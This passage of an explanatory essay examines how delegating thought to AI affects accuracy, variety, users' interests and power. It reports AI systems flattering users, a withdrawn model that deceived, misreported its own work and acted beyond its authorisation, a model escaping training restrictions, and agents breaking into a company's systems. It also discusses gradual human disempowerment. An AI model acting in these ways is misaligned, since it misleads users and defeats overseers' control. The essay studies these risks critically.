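The effect also depends on how independent people's errors were before they used AI. Many read the same newspapers or saw the same surgeon, so their errors were never completely unrelated. AI may also make each person more accurate. Suppose it halves the typical individual error from ten days to five but raises the correlation between errors to 0.6. The average of a hundred people's estimates would then have a standard deviation of about 3.9 days. Without AI, it would be one day if their errors were independent and 5.5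 days if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. So a shared AI system could make each person more accurate while making the group's average either more or less accurate.

The woman with the worn knee may reasonably care only about her own error, because nobody will average her decision with anyone else's. But juries, committees and electorates depend on members who can make up for each other's mistakes, and anyone who wants a second opinion depends on the same thing. If the woman takes the chatbot's advice to the nurse, and the nurse has asked the same chatbot the same question, their agreement adds little. Neither may realise this. The student who had never used ChatGPT but got its code from her friends was relying on it too, although she at least guessed where the code came from.

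Stack Overflow's *AI is becoming a second brain* warns of an "algorithmic monoculture" in which people get their beliefs from whichever chatbot they use and can pass them on to friends who don't use AI. The company has an obvious interest in persuading people to ask each other, and the article doesn't measure how similar people's beliefs have become. But the worry about second-hand beliefs fits what the students described.

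Shared errors would probably not affect everyone equally. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Myung and colleagues that tested models on everyday knowledge from 16 countries and found that they did better on cultures that are better represented online. If a town's customs are barely documented online, residents who ask the same system about those customs might all get the same wrong answer. They would be more likely to notice the error if they still asked each other.

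### Better work that is more alike

People can also become more alike even where nobody is making a mistake. In a 2024 paper cited in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), Doshi and Hauser reported that help from AI made individual stories better but more similar to each other. If thirty pupils ask a chatbot for a ghost story idea and it often suggests a lighthouse, each pupil may write a better story than she would have alone, but many of the stories will be about lighthouses, and no pupil would notice this from reading only her own.

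Hou and colleagues interviewed a student who still asked friends for their solutions because each had a different style. He compared this with handwriting and said that "AI will only give you Times New Roman". A uniform style can make it easier for programmers to take over each other's code. Uniformity would be less useful if they also chose the same approach to a problem and it turned out to be a bad one.

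Textbooks and bestsellers make people more alike too, and AI doesn't reduce variety everywhere. Han and colleagues found that as public discussion on Stack Overflow shrank, the remaining questions were spread more evenly across topics, because people were asking fewer of the common ones. This finding doesn't measure the variety of the answers people were getting in private.

The loss of variety might be more serious for a community's traditions than for ghost stories. Zahra and colleagues suggest that if people keep consulting an AI built on foreign assumptions, they may start to see their own community's knowledge as less authoritative than the AI's answers. They call this a hypothesis, and the research they cite on what people lose by offloading was done in Western countries. Researchers could test it by finding out whether young people in such communities have stopped asking their elders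 questions, or whether they use AI mostly for things the elders never knew.

### Questions that nobody would have asked

All these losses depend on AI replacing an exchange between people, and often there would have been no exchange. According to Hou and colleagues, students avoid asking for help because they fear being a burden or looking foolish, and earlier research found that AI removes many of these fears. One student told them that he used to spend whole evenings stuck on a problem, but with AI he could find the fault quickly and get back to programming, which he enjoyed. When someone asks an AI a question she would otherwise have dropped, no conversation with a classmate or contribution to the public record is lost.

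AI may also pass on expert knowledge to people who don't know any experts. Jiang cites field experiments in which AI assistants helped programmers complete more work, with larger gains for the less experienced. Some of the help those beginners received had come from experienced programmers who answered questions on sites like Stack Overflow. A notebook can't spread knowledge this way because it contains only what its owner has already found out.

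This reply is strongest for people who had nobody to ask, and it may not apply to a student whose friends are in the next room. The two effects are also hard to compare. Anyone can look up how far the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow has fallen, but that count never included questions people were too embarrassed to post. To compare the effects, researchers would have to ask people, soon after they used an AI, what they would have done without it, such as asking a friend or giving up.

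The balance could also change. Beginners today get answers that an AI learned partly from twenty years of public discussion, without facing the rudeness that drove some people out of that discussion. In ten years, beginners may have a better AI, but they will have fewer places to check its answers if nobody has kept the discussion going.

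## Does an AI have interests, and are they unlike human ones?

A programmer who answers a stranger's question on Stack Overflow may want to help or to build a reputation, and other users can usually guess which. When someone asks an AI assistant the same question, the answer comes from a system that a company built and runs, and it is harder to say whether anyone or anything wants something from the exchange.

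An AI system could have interests in more than one sense. It might have welfare, so that things could go well or badly for it, or it might only have goals that it reliably acts on. The company that runs it also has commercial interests, which the system can serve without having any interests of its own.

The worry about delegating decisions to AI is that a system may steer towards something its user wouldn't choose, or that a company may gain at the user's expense. This would be just as serious if AI systems felt nothing. Similarly, if a landlord locks his tenant's thermostat at 16 degrees, the thermostat gains nothing, but the landlord pays less for fuel and the tenant is cold.

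Freire and colleagues likewise separate agency from experience, and warn that a system's competence doesn't by itself imply that it has feelings or a welfare. But the two may be connected. On one theory, part of harming someone is frustrating her desires, so a system with real desires would be closer to having a welfare, though it might also need to be conscious. Whether any AI has a welfare matters a great deal for how people should treat AI, but much less for whether the woman with the worn knee should take its advice.

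### Does a language model want anything?

We can explain what a thermostat does without saying it has desires, but language models are harder to classify. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether these models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They conclude that the models represent the world, but that the evidence for the rest is inconclusive.

Their main example of representation is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. This second program was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model seems to have kept track of a board it was never shown, which is something like having beliefs about the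 board.

Desires require more, because a system that wants something should act in ways that tend to bring it about. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents give this view some support. An agent can divide a large programming job into parts, write the code, run tests and change its plan when a test fails, so it is natural to say that the agent wants the program to work.

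They also give reasons for doubt. The agent's goal comes from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. An agent's training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape its behaviour, and these may not add up to one coherent set of aims. They think the most serious problem is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, whereas a person who wanted to visit Paris wouldn't usually lose interest because a friend had phrased the question another way.

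A model that behaves inconsistently across conversations could still have goals and beliefs, for either of two reasons. Each conversation might involve a separate short-lived agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different users different things because that pleases them. Its inconsistency would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

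Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that AI can act successfully without needing to understand. A sea wave also has effects, but it can't learn to have better ones, whereas developers can train ChatGPT to improve. Floridi therefore counts ChatGPT as a new kind of agent, though one that doesn't think or reason. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, adds that such systems have no intentions either.

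Floridi supports this partly with mistakes that language models made at the time, such as failing to name "Laura's mother's only daughter". He acknowledged that developers were already correcting such errors, so his case can't depend on them for long. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and deny that language models are autonomous agents, because the models don't generate their own norms or goals. Better performance alone would not remove this objection.

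All sides in the dispute could agree that an agent given a task will often work towards completing it. If the woman's agent always chose the more expensive of two equally good clinics, she would want to know about it, whether or not the agent had a desire in any deeper sense. But the dispute does affect what she should expect next. If the agent really wanted her to use the more expensive clinic, it might look for another way to get her there when she blocked its first attempt. If it had only picked up a habit of choosing the first clinic on a list, reordering the list would solve the problem.

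### Assistants that agree too much

The clearest evidence that models steer towards outcomes their users might not choose is their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure people too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they had behaved badly. Other forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51 per cent of the time.

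The technology news site The Decoder describes one example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided any.

Sycophantic replies change what people think of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot came away about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were keener to use the chatbot again.

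So users like sycophancy when they get it, but it can work against other things they want. A woman who asks whether she was unfair to her sister usually wants to know the answer, and she may also want to preserve the relationship. A reply that pleases her that evening can work against both. Developers may not want sycophancy either, but Cheng and colleagues point out that companies have little commercial reason to remove a fault that brings people back.

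The models' sycophancy has a simpler possible explanation than the stable goal that Goldstein and Levinstein mention, pleasing the user. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems. If the raters tend to prefer agreement, the model may learn to agree without any aim beyond that. One test would be to give the model a user who clearly enjoys being contradicted. The model would start contradicting that user if it aimed to please, but would keep agreeing if it had only a habit of doing so. The results on sycophancy don't settle which explanation is closer to the truth.

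The comparison with people also needs care because the forum's members were strangers with no friendship to protect. The woman's friends might take her side more readily. The models included GPT-4o and some from the Llama 3 family. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates in 2026 products could be higher or lower.

### A model that went beyond its instructions

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor and at times failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model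 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. Employers can have the same problem with a very determined human assistant.

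Other OpenAI systems crossed limits that year. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different model, which was meant to work offline during training, got round the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Digital Trends reports an earlier and larger case in which agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment.

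These reports show that a developer can't be sure of getting the conduct it wants, but not that the systems had lasting aims of their own. When GPT-6.1 Astra went too far in tests, it was mostly pursuing a task that somebody had set. If the woman tells her agent to get her an earlier appointment with the surgeon, and it finds a hospital password in her email, logs in and moves another patient's appointment, it has served her goal by means she would never have allowed. The agent hasn't acquired an aim of its own, though what it did could cause more harm than a mild preference for one clinic would.

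The model's false reports about its own work are more worrying, because they could look like an attempt to avoid correction. But the model might instead have learned that raters reward accounts of finished work, or it might describe its own actions badly. OpenAI said it would investigate what had made the new model worse. The press reports describe the faults in general terms and give no figures for how often they occurred, so it is hard to judge how much the model differed from its predecessor. A stronger case that the model has its own aims would need evidence that it produces the same unrequested outcome across many unrelated tasks and changes its methods to reach it.

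### How assistants earn money

The company's interests are much easier to establish. Until 2026, OpenAI depended mainly on subscriptions and sales to businesses, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI to test ads in ChatGPT, hoping for more revenue*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort" and warned that people might stop trusting ChatGPT if they thought commercial interests affected its answers. But only around five per cent of users were paying, according to estimates from early 2025 cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*.

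OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the United States. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported on 21 October that the ads had reached 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. By September they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a report that bookings were on course to reach $2.5 billion for the whole year.

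OpenAI says it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT tells people. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that the company repeated this in October, when it announced advertisements with pictures. OpenAI also said when the tests began that it would keep advertisements out of conversations about health. If it has kept to that, the woman saw none when she asked about her knee, though she might see one if she then asked for comfortable walking shoes.

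A labelled advertisement below an answer is like one beside a newspaper article, which readers are used to. Newer formats are less familiar. The Decoder describes plans to let users question an advertiser inside the chat, and Reuters says that OpenAI has begun testing agents that businesses sponsor. A user who has spent ten minutes talking to ChatGPT about her stairs may find it harder to remember that the next replies are on behalf of a company that sells stairlifts.

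Even if advertisers never affect an answer, advertising gives the company a reason to want more conversations, since each one is another chance to show an ad. Subscriptions give it a reason to want people to renew. Neither reason has to conflict with the user's interests, and a company that gave bad advice would lose customers who noticed. The conflict arises when people can't easily tell good advice from pleasant advice, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. There, what users would pay for differed from what would help them, even though no advertising was involved.

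### Companies, committees and paid advisers

The provider's interest in making money is like human interests, and patients already meet it in their doctors. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend surgery, just as a financial adviser on commission has a reason to recommend the fund that pays him. The woman can allow for such a bias because she can guess its direction, and she can ask the surgeon how he gets paid. She could ask the same about a chatbot, whose maker may earn more if she keeps talking.

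Goals that no individual person has aren't new either. Suppose a hospital has a board of three, and its rules say that it should buy a robot for knee operations if the robot is affordable, safer for patients and acceptable to the surgeons. The members vote on each question separately:

| Board member | Affordable? | Safer? | Acceptable to surgeons? | Own view on buying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
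| Brenda | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Carl | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

Each question gets two votes out of three, so the board buys the robot under its own rules, although every member thinks it shouldn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use such voting puzzles to argue that a group can be an agent whose judgements don't simply copy those of its members. In a 2021 article on group agency and artificial intelligence, List compares such groups with AI systems. Both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, so they raise similar questions about who is responsible for what they do.

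This comparison takes away some of AI's strangeness, because people already live among powerful agents that aren't human and have laws, auditors and courts for dealing with them. But a company acts through people. A nurse at the hospital can refuse to use the robot, tell a journalist about it or resign, and she knows from her own life what it would be like to lose a summer of walking. A board also leaves minutes that could show how it came to buy a machine nobody wanted. A language model's tendencies, by contrast, come from training, and its developer may discover them only by testing the finished model, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

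The motives also differ. A courtier who flatters a king usually hopes for favour or fears for his position, and the king can watch for signs of either. A sycophantic chatbot flatters a stranger who can't promote or dismiss it. An employee who falsely claims to have finished a task may be afraid of being fired, but there is no good evidence that a model is afraid of anything. Because the behaviour looks familiar, people naturally assume the usual human motive, which may lead them to predict the AI's next actions wrongly. The case for calling AI's interests "unlike human ones" is strongest here, because they may not be interests in any full sense.

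This strangeness needn't change the effect on the user. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The sycophantic replies made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and did about equal harm whichever source people believed in. The main difference with a chatbot is that it flatters more often and is always available.

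### Slot machines, cigarettes and phones

The strongest objection to treating AI as a special case is that many older tools also serve other people's interests. Philosophers writing about scaffolding have mostly described helpful tools, such as a diary or a well-organised kitchen. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett call these cases benign and argue that there are also hostile ones. Hostile scaffolding depends on the same human ability to rely on things outside the head, but it undermines or exploits the user and serves someone else's interests.

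Their leading example is the electronic gambling machine. Timms (2023), in *Hostile Scaffolding (MA Dissertation)*, describes a technique called virtual reel mapping. In an invented example, a slot machine has three reels, each with 20 positions, only one of which shows the jackpot symbol. A player watching the reels would reasonably put the chance of three jackpots at 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000. But a chip determines where each reel stops by picking one of 60 numbers, only one of which leads to the jackpot symbol. The real chance is therefore 1 in 60 × 60 × 60, or 1 in 216,000, which is 27 times lower than it looks.

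The designer can also assign many of the spare numbers to the positions just above and below the jackpot. The player then keeps seeing the jackpot stop one place away and feels that she is getting close. She is judging the odds from a visible object instead of calculating them, as people sensibly do with dice or a roulette wheel, and the designer exploits that habit. Casinos also track individual players, which lets them adapt their offers to each person.

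None of this requires the machine to want anything. Timms and Spurrett draw on the biological idea of the extended phenotype, that an organism's genes can have effects outside its body, including on how other animals behave. A cuckoo chick gets a smaller bird to feed it by exploiting responses that normally help the bird raise its own young. A slot machine likewise exploits responses that serve people well in other situations.

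Gambling machines aren't the only such tools. Spurrett, in *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies*, begins with the cigarette, which its makers refined in ways that made taking nicotine more harmful. Timms also discusses Twitter's use of features borrowed from games. In 2025, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the biologist Rob Brooks argued that smartphones can be parasites on their users. A parasite lives off its host at the host's expense. Phones were closer to partners at first, because they helped people find their way and keep in touch, but many apps now hold users' attention to benefit the companies behind them, while users lose sleep or time with friends. If that is right, it would be odd to describe the phone simply as part of the user's mind.

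The parasite comparison is useful because a tapeworm has no plan. Tapeworms that got more out of their hosts left more offspring. An app or chatbot could become harmful in much the same way if a company kept whichever version people used most without asking why. The parasite is a better comparison for sycophancy than the slot machine, because casinos benefit from a deliberate design, whereas a company might get a flattering chatbot just by following its users' ratings.

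By Timms and Spurrett's definition, a chatbot is hostile only if it serves somebody else by leaving the user worse off, so its maker's profit alone doesn't make it hostile. An assistant that finds a user a good physiotherapist and shows her a labelled advertisement for shoes would be benign. One that kept her coming back by assuring her she had been right to quarrel with her sister would be much closer to a hostile tool such as a slot machine.

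Philosophers took a paper notebook as their model of an outside aid to thought, but a notebook's maker has unusually little influence over its use and little to gain from it. The maker can't see what Otto writes, can't alter the pages after he has bought it and earns nothing more when he opens it. Few other aids are like this. Newspapers have owners, shops sell good positions on their shelves, and search engines sell space above their results. Even a pain diary could be a gift from a drug company. A good deal of what seems new about AI in comparison with a notebook seems already familiar from phones.

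The objection doesn't cover every case. A slot machine does what the casino wants, and an app that wastes its user's evening does what its maker gets paid for. But when GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, it served neither the user nor OpenAI, which gave up a planned release because of it. Older tools also fail in ways that help nobody, but a burst boiler stops heating the house, whereas the model kept working, often competently, to finish a task in a way that nobody had authorised. Notebooks, cigarettes and slot machines can't do that, though employees and sheepdogs always could.

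## Does delegating thought to AI shift power away from people?

The woman with the worn knee keeps the right to decide about her operation. She can ignore whatever her assistant recommends and phone the surgeon whenever she likes. But asking it could still reduce her power, because someone can keep the right to decide and have little influence over what happens, like a busy manager who signs whatever her deputy puts on her desk.

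### The right to decide and control of the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

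Their explanation is about who knows what. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if she hasn't looked into the matter, she might replace his plan with a worse one. Unless his aims are far from hers, she does better to accept his plan. He then has real authority without formal authority. Bosses lose more control this way when they have too many decisions to look into or when a decision is urgent.

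Aghion and Tirole were writing about organisations, so applying their model to an AI assistant is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let *E* be the probability that the woman finds out for herself which treatment suits her best, and *e* the probability that the assistant works out which one to recommend. If she knows, she chooses for herself. If she doesn't know but the assistant has a recommendation, she follows it. If neither knows, she does nothing. The assistant's real authority is the probability that its choice settles the matter:

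(1 − *E*)*e*

Count the best treatment for her as worth 1 and doing nothing as worth 0. The assistant's choice is worth *a* to her on average. If it always chose what she would have chosen with full knowledge, *a* would be 1, and *a* is lower if the assistant gives weight to things she doesn't care about. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the time and trouble of finding things out, is:

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*

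Suppose she used to research most decisions herself, with some help from a mediocre assistant. Now she has a much better assistant and does very little research:

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| She finds out for herself (*E*) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The assistant has a recommendation (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The assistant's real authority | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Neither knows | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Her benefit if *a* is 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
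| Her benefit if *a* is 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The assistant now controls most of her decisions, but whether she is worse off depends on how well its choices suit her. She gains if *a* is 0.9 and loses if *a* is 0.6. She breaks even when *a* is about 0.76, where 0.6 + 0.2*a* equals 0.1 + 0.855*a*.

A better assistant can leave her worse off only because she has stopped finding things out for herself. If she had the better assistant but still did as much research as before, her benefit would be 0.94 with the higher value of *a* and 0.83 with the lower one, each higher than any benefit in the table for the same value of *a*.

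A notebook can't make choices, so unless someone else has printed advice in it, it has no real authority over a patient's decisions, however often she opens it. It may even increase her control, because rereading her entries can help her work out which treatment suits her.

### Why people might stop finding out

A better assistant gives her less reason to do her own research. Each percentage point she adds to *E* raises her benefit by 1 − *ea* of a point. If *a* is 0.9, that is 0.55 of a point with the mediocre assistant but only about 0.15 with the better one. Aghion and Tirole find that bosses likewise look into fewer matters when their subordinates are capable and share their aims.

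This can be sensible, since she no longer has to spend her evenings reading about knees. If she knew *a* exactly and chose how much research to do, the effort she saved would make up for any benefit she lost.

Suppose she thinks *a* is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. She will value another point of *E* at 0.15 of a point when it is worth 0.43 to her, so she will do too little research. People could easily overestimate *a* in this way, because they tend to like sycophantic assistants and can't see what an assistant has left out. *E* can also fall without her choosing it, if she gets out of practice at comparing treatments or loses touch with her friend the nurse.

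In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has a reason not to check everything, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort. An AI assistant presumably compares treatments just as thoroughly however often its user overrules it. The user therefore has one advantage over a boss, because she can check the advice as much as she likes without making it worse.

### Assistants that change people's opinions

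The model assumes that what suits her is fixed and covers only whether she gets it. An assistant might also change what she wants or what she believes about her options.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) cites a preprint by Williams-Ceci and colleagues from the same year, which reports that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on societal issues.

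*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. People who write alone search their memories for something to say, while people who write with AI spend more of their time judging and developing its suggestions. Someone who would have thought first of her cousin's experience of online bullying might instead improve the AI's sentence about keeping in touch with relatives. She can delete that sentence, but the AI has still influenced which ideas she considers.

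Newspaper columns also change opinions, but their readers know that the writer is arguing for something. The people in these experiments, by contrast, were writing their own posts.

Conversation can have a large effect as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a British policy question by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Before and after, people rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something unpolitical. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion and how much further the AI moved it:

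| Persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

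The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI reply as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The results may therefore not apply to spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver words that quickly.

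The researchers had told the AI to persuade, which ordinary users' assistants usually aren't told to do. The results show what a campaign or a company could do with such a system. They don't by themselves show that people lost control of their opinions, since changing one's mind after hearing new facts is often a good thing. But someone who has heard ten true arguments for a policy and none against it may feel well informed without being in a good position to choose. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger with people who knew less about the issue, who are the least able to notice what it has left out.

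### Lost control in real conversations

Experiments show how AI can affect people's opinions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a local forest has an AI write a public comment for her, and the comment doesn't reflect her views.

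The researchers usually couldn't tell what a user valued or what she did after the conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a user kept asking Claude to decide for her. A doctor also has the potential to disempower a patient, because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness, but he may use that control entirely for her good.

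Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

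Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some people had been harmed. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, for example about conspiracies against them, and some had ended relationships because of these beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

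In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs also got more approval, perhaps because the users didn't know the beliefs were false. The potential for disempowerment became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems or to rate such conversations.

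These rates have several limitations. The researchers studied one company's chatbot, and some of them worked for that company. Claude models sorted the conversations. Their ratings were nearly always within one grade of a human's, but one grade can be the difference between mild and moderate. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who later regretted a decision and never came back to say so. They think the true rates of harm are probably higher.

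Their definition also leaves out much of what Aghion and Tirole would call a shift in real authority. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people defer to someone or lose a skill they no longer need, such as navigating by the stars. A man who lets Claude plan all his meals and enjoys them has given up real authority over his dinner, but they wouldn't call him disempowered. So their figures may greatly understate how much real authority has shifted, though much of that shift may be harmless.

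### If institutions stopped needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system plotting to take over. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but even more because these institutions have always needed people to work and think for them.

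They use the example of coffee, which someone in a rich country can reliably buy because farmers, drivers and baristas all benefit from supplying it. She can pay because somebody needs her work too. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would ordinary people's influence over what the economy produces.

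Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation, and even a dictator has to worry that his police may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which can take less notice of their citizens. If AI also did the work of the police, the government would no longer depend on officers who could refuse its orders.

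They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could write and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful idea might last much longer.

Competition would push all this forward. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind others. Attempts to fix one problem could make another worse. If the government supported everyone who had lost their wages, for example, people would depend on it more than ever, at a time when it no longer depended on their taxes.

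Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first become richer and safer while growing less and less able to change how their society works. In the worst case, AI companies or AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so making each system obey its designers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

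The argument depends on AI becoming able to do nearly all human work more cheaply than people can. The comparison with oil is also inconclusive. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, though it was already a democracy and kept taxing its citizens' wages.

The argument also concerns employers and governments more than private advice. When the woman asks a chatbot about her knee, her employer still needs her as much as before. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that private delegation could lead to the larger problem because, before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If the reporters at one local newspaper let AI write editorials that don't quite express their views, the paper might publish so much more that it drives its rival out of business. The town's public debate would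 then reflect its journalists' values less, though nobody chose that outcome.

### Power that nobody checks

The analysis of real authority is based only on how well things turn out for the user, so an assistant whose choices always suited her would leave her no worse off, even if it made every decision. Philip Pettit would disagree. He argues that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but the master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to stay on his good side. Pettit calls this domination, and he judges it by whether the people under the power can check it, however kindly they are treated.

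In the earlier example, suppose the woman's assistant makes choices that suit her well, with *a* at 0.9, until the company changes it and *a* falls to 0.6. If this happens while she still does most of her own research, her benefit falls from 0.78 to 0.72. If it happens after she has come to rely on the assistant, her benefit falls from 0.87 to 0.61, a loss about four times as large. The company could make this change without giving her a say, even if it never does.

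Companies have made such changes. Bye and Kuhlmann report that after China restricted AI services that encourage emotional dependence, major platforms removed their companion features and cut millions of users off from what they had built up. The restriction was meant to protect people and may have protected many. But Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions that overrule people's accounts of their own experience should give their reasons and let those people challenge the decision. Pettit's view suggests much the same remedy, because a better-behaved company would still have unchecked power. Users would need something like a right to be told about changes, a right to take their records elsewhere, or a regulator they could complain to.

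Pettit's theory is about power held by people and groups. An AI system could dominate someone by itself only if it counts as an agent in the relevant sense, which philosophers dispute. The company that runs the system clearly can dominate people, and so could a government that controlled the company. A notebook can't dominate its owner, though a thief or a forger might gain some power over her by getting hold of it.

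### Can people simply stop?

One objection is that nobody forces people to use AI. A user who dislikes an assistant can switch to another or go back to thinking for herself, so the company has a reason to treat her well.

This is a real check, but the right to leave is a kind of formal authority, and people have to know when to use it. If the woman has stopped finding out what suits her, she may not notice that the assistant has got worse. Journalists or consumer groups could notice for her by comparing assistants, as they already compare washing machines.

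Overruling an agent can also cost money. Aghion and Tirole discuss cases where a subordinate acts first and the boss can stop him later, but only at some expense. Suppose the woman's agent books a physiotherapy clinic, and cancelling would cost her £40. She will keep the booking unless she thinks another clinic is worth over £40 more to her, so the agent's choice can stand even when she would have preferred a different clinic.

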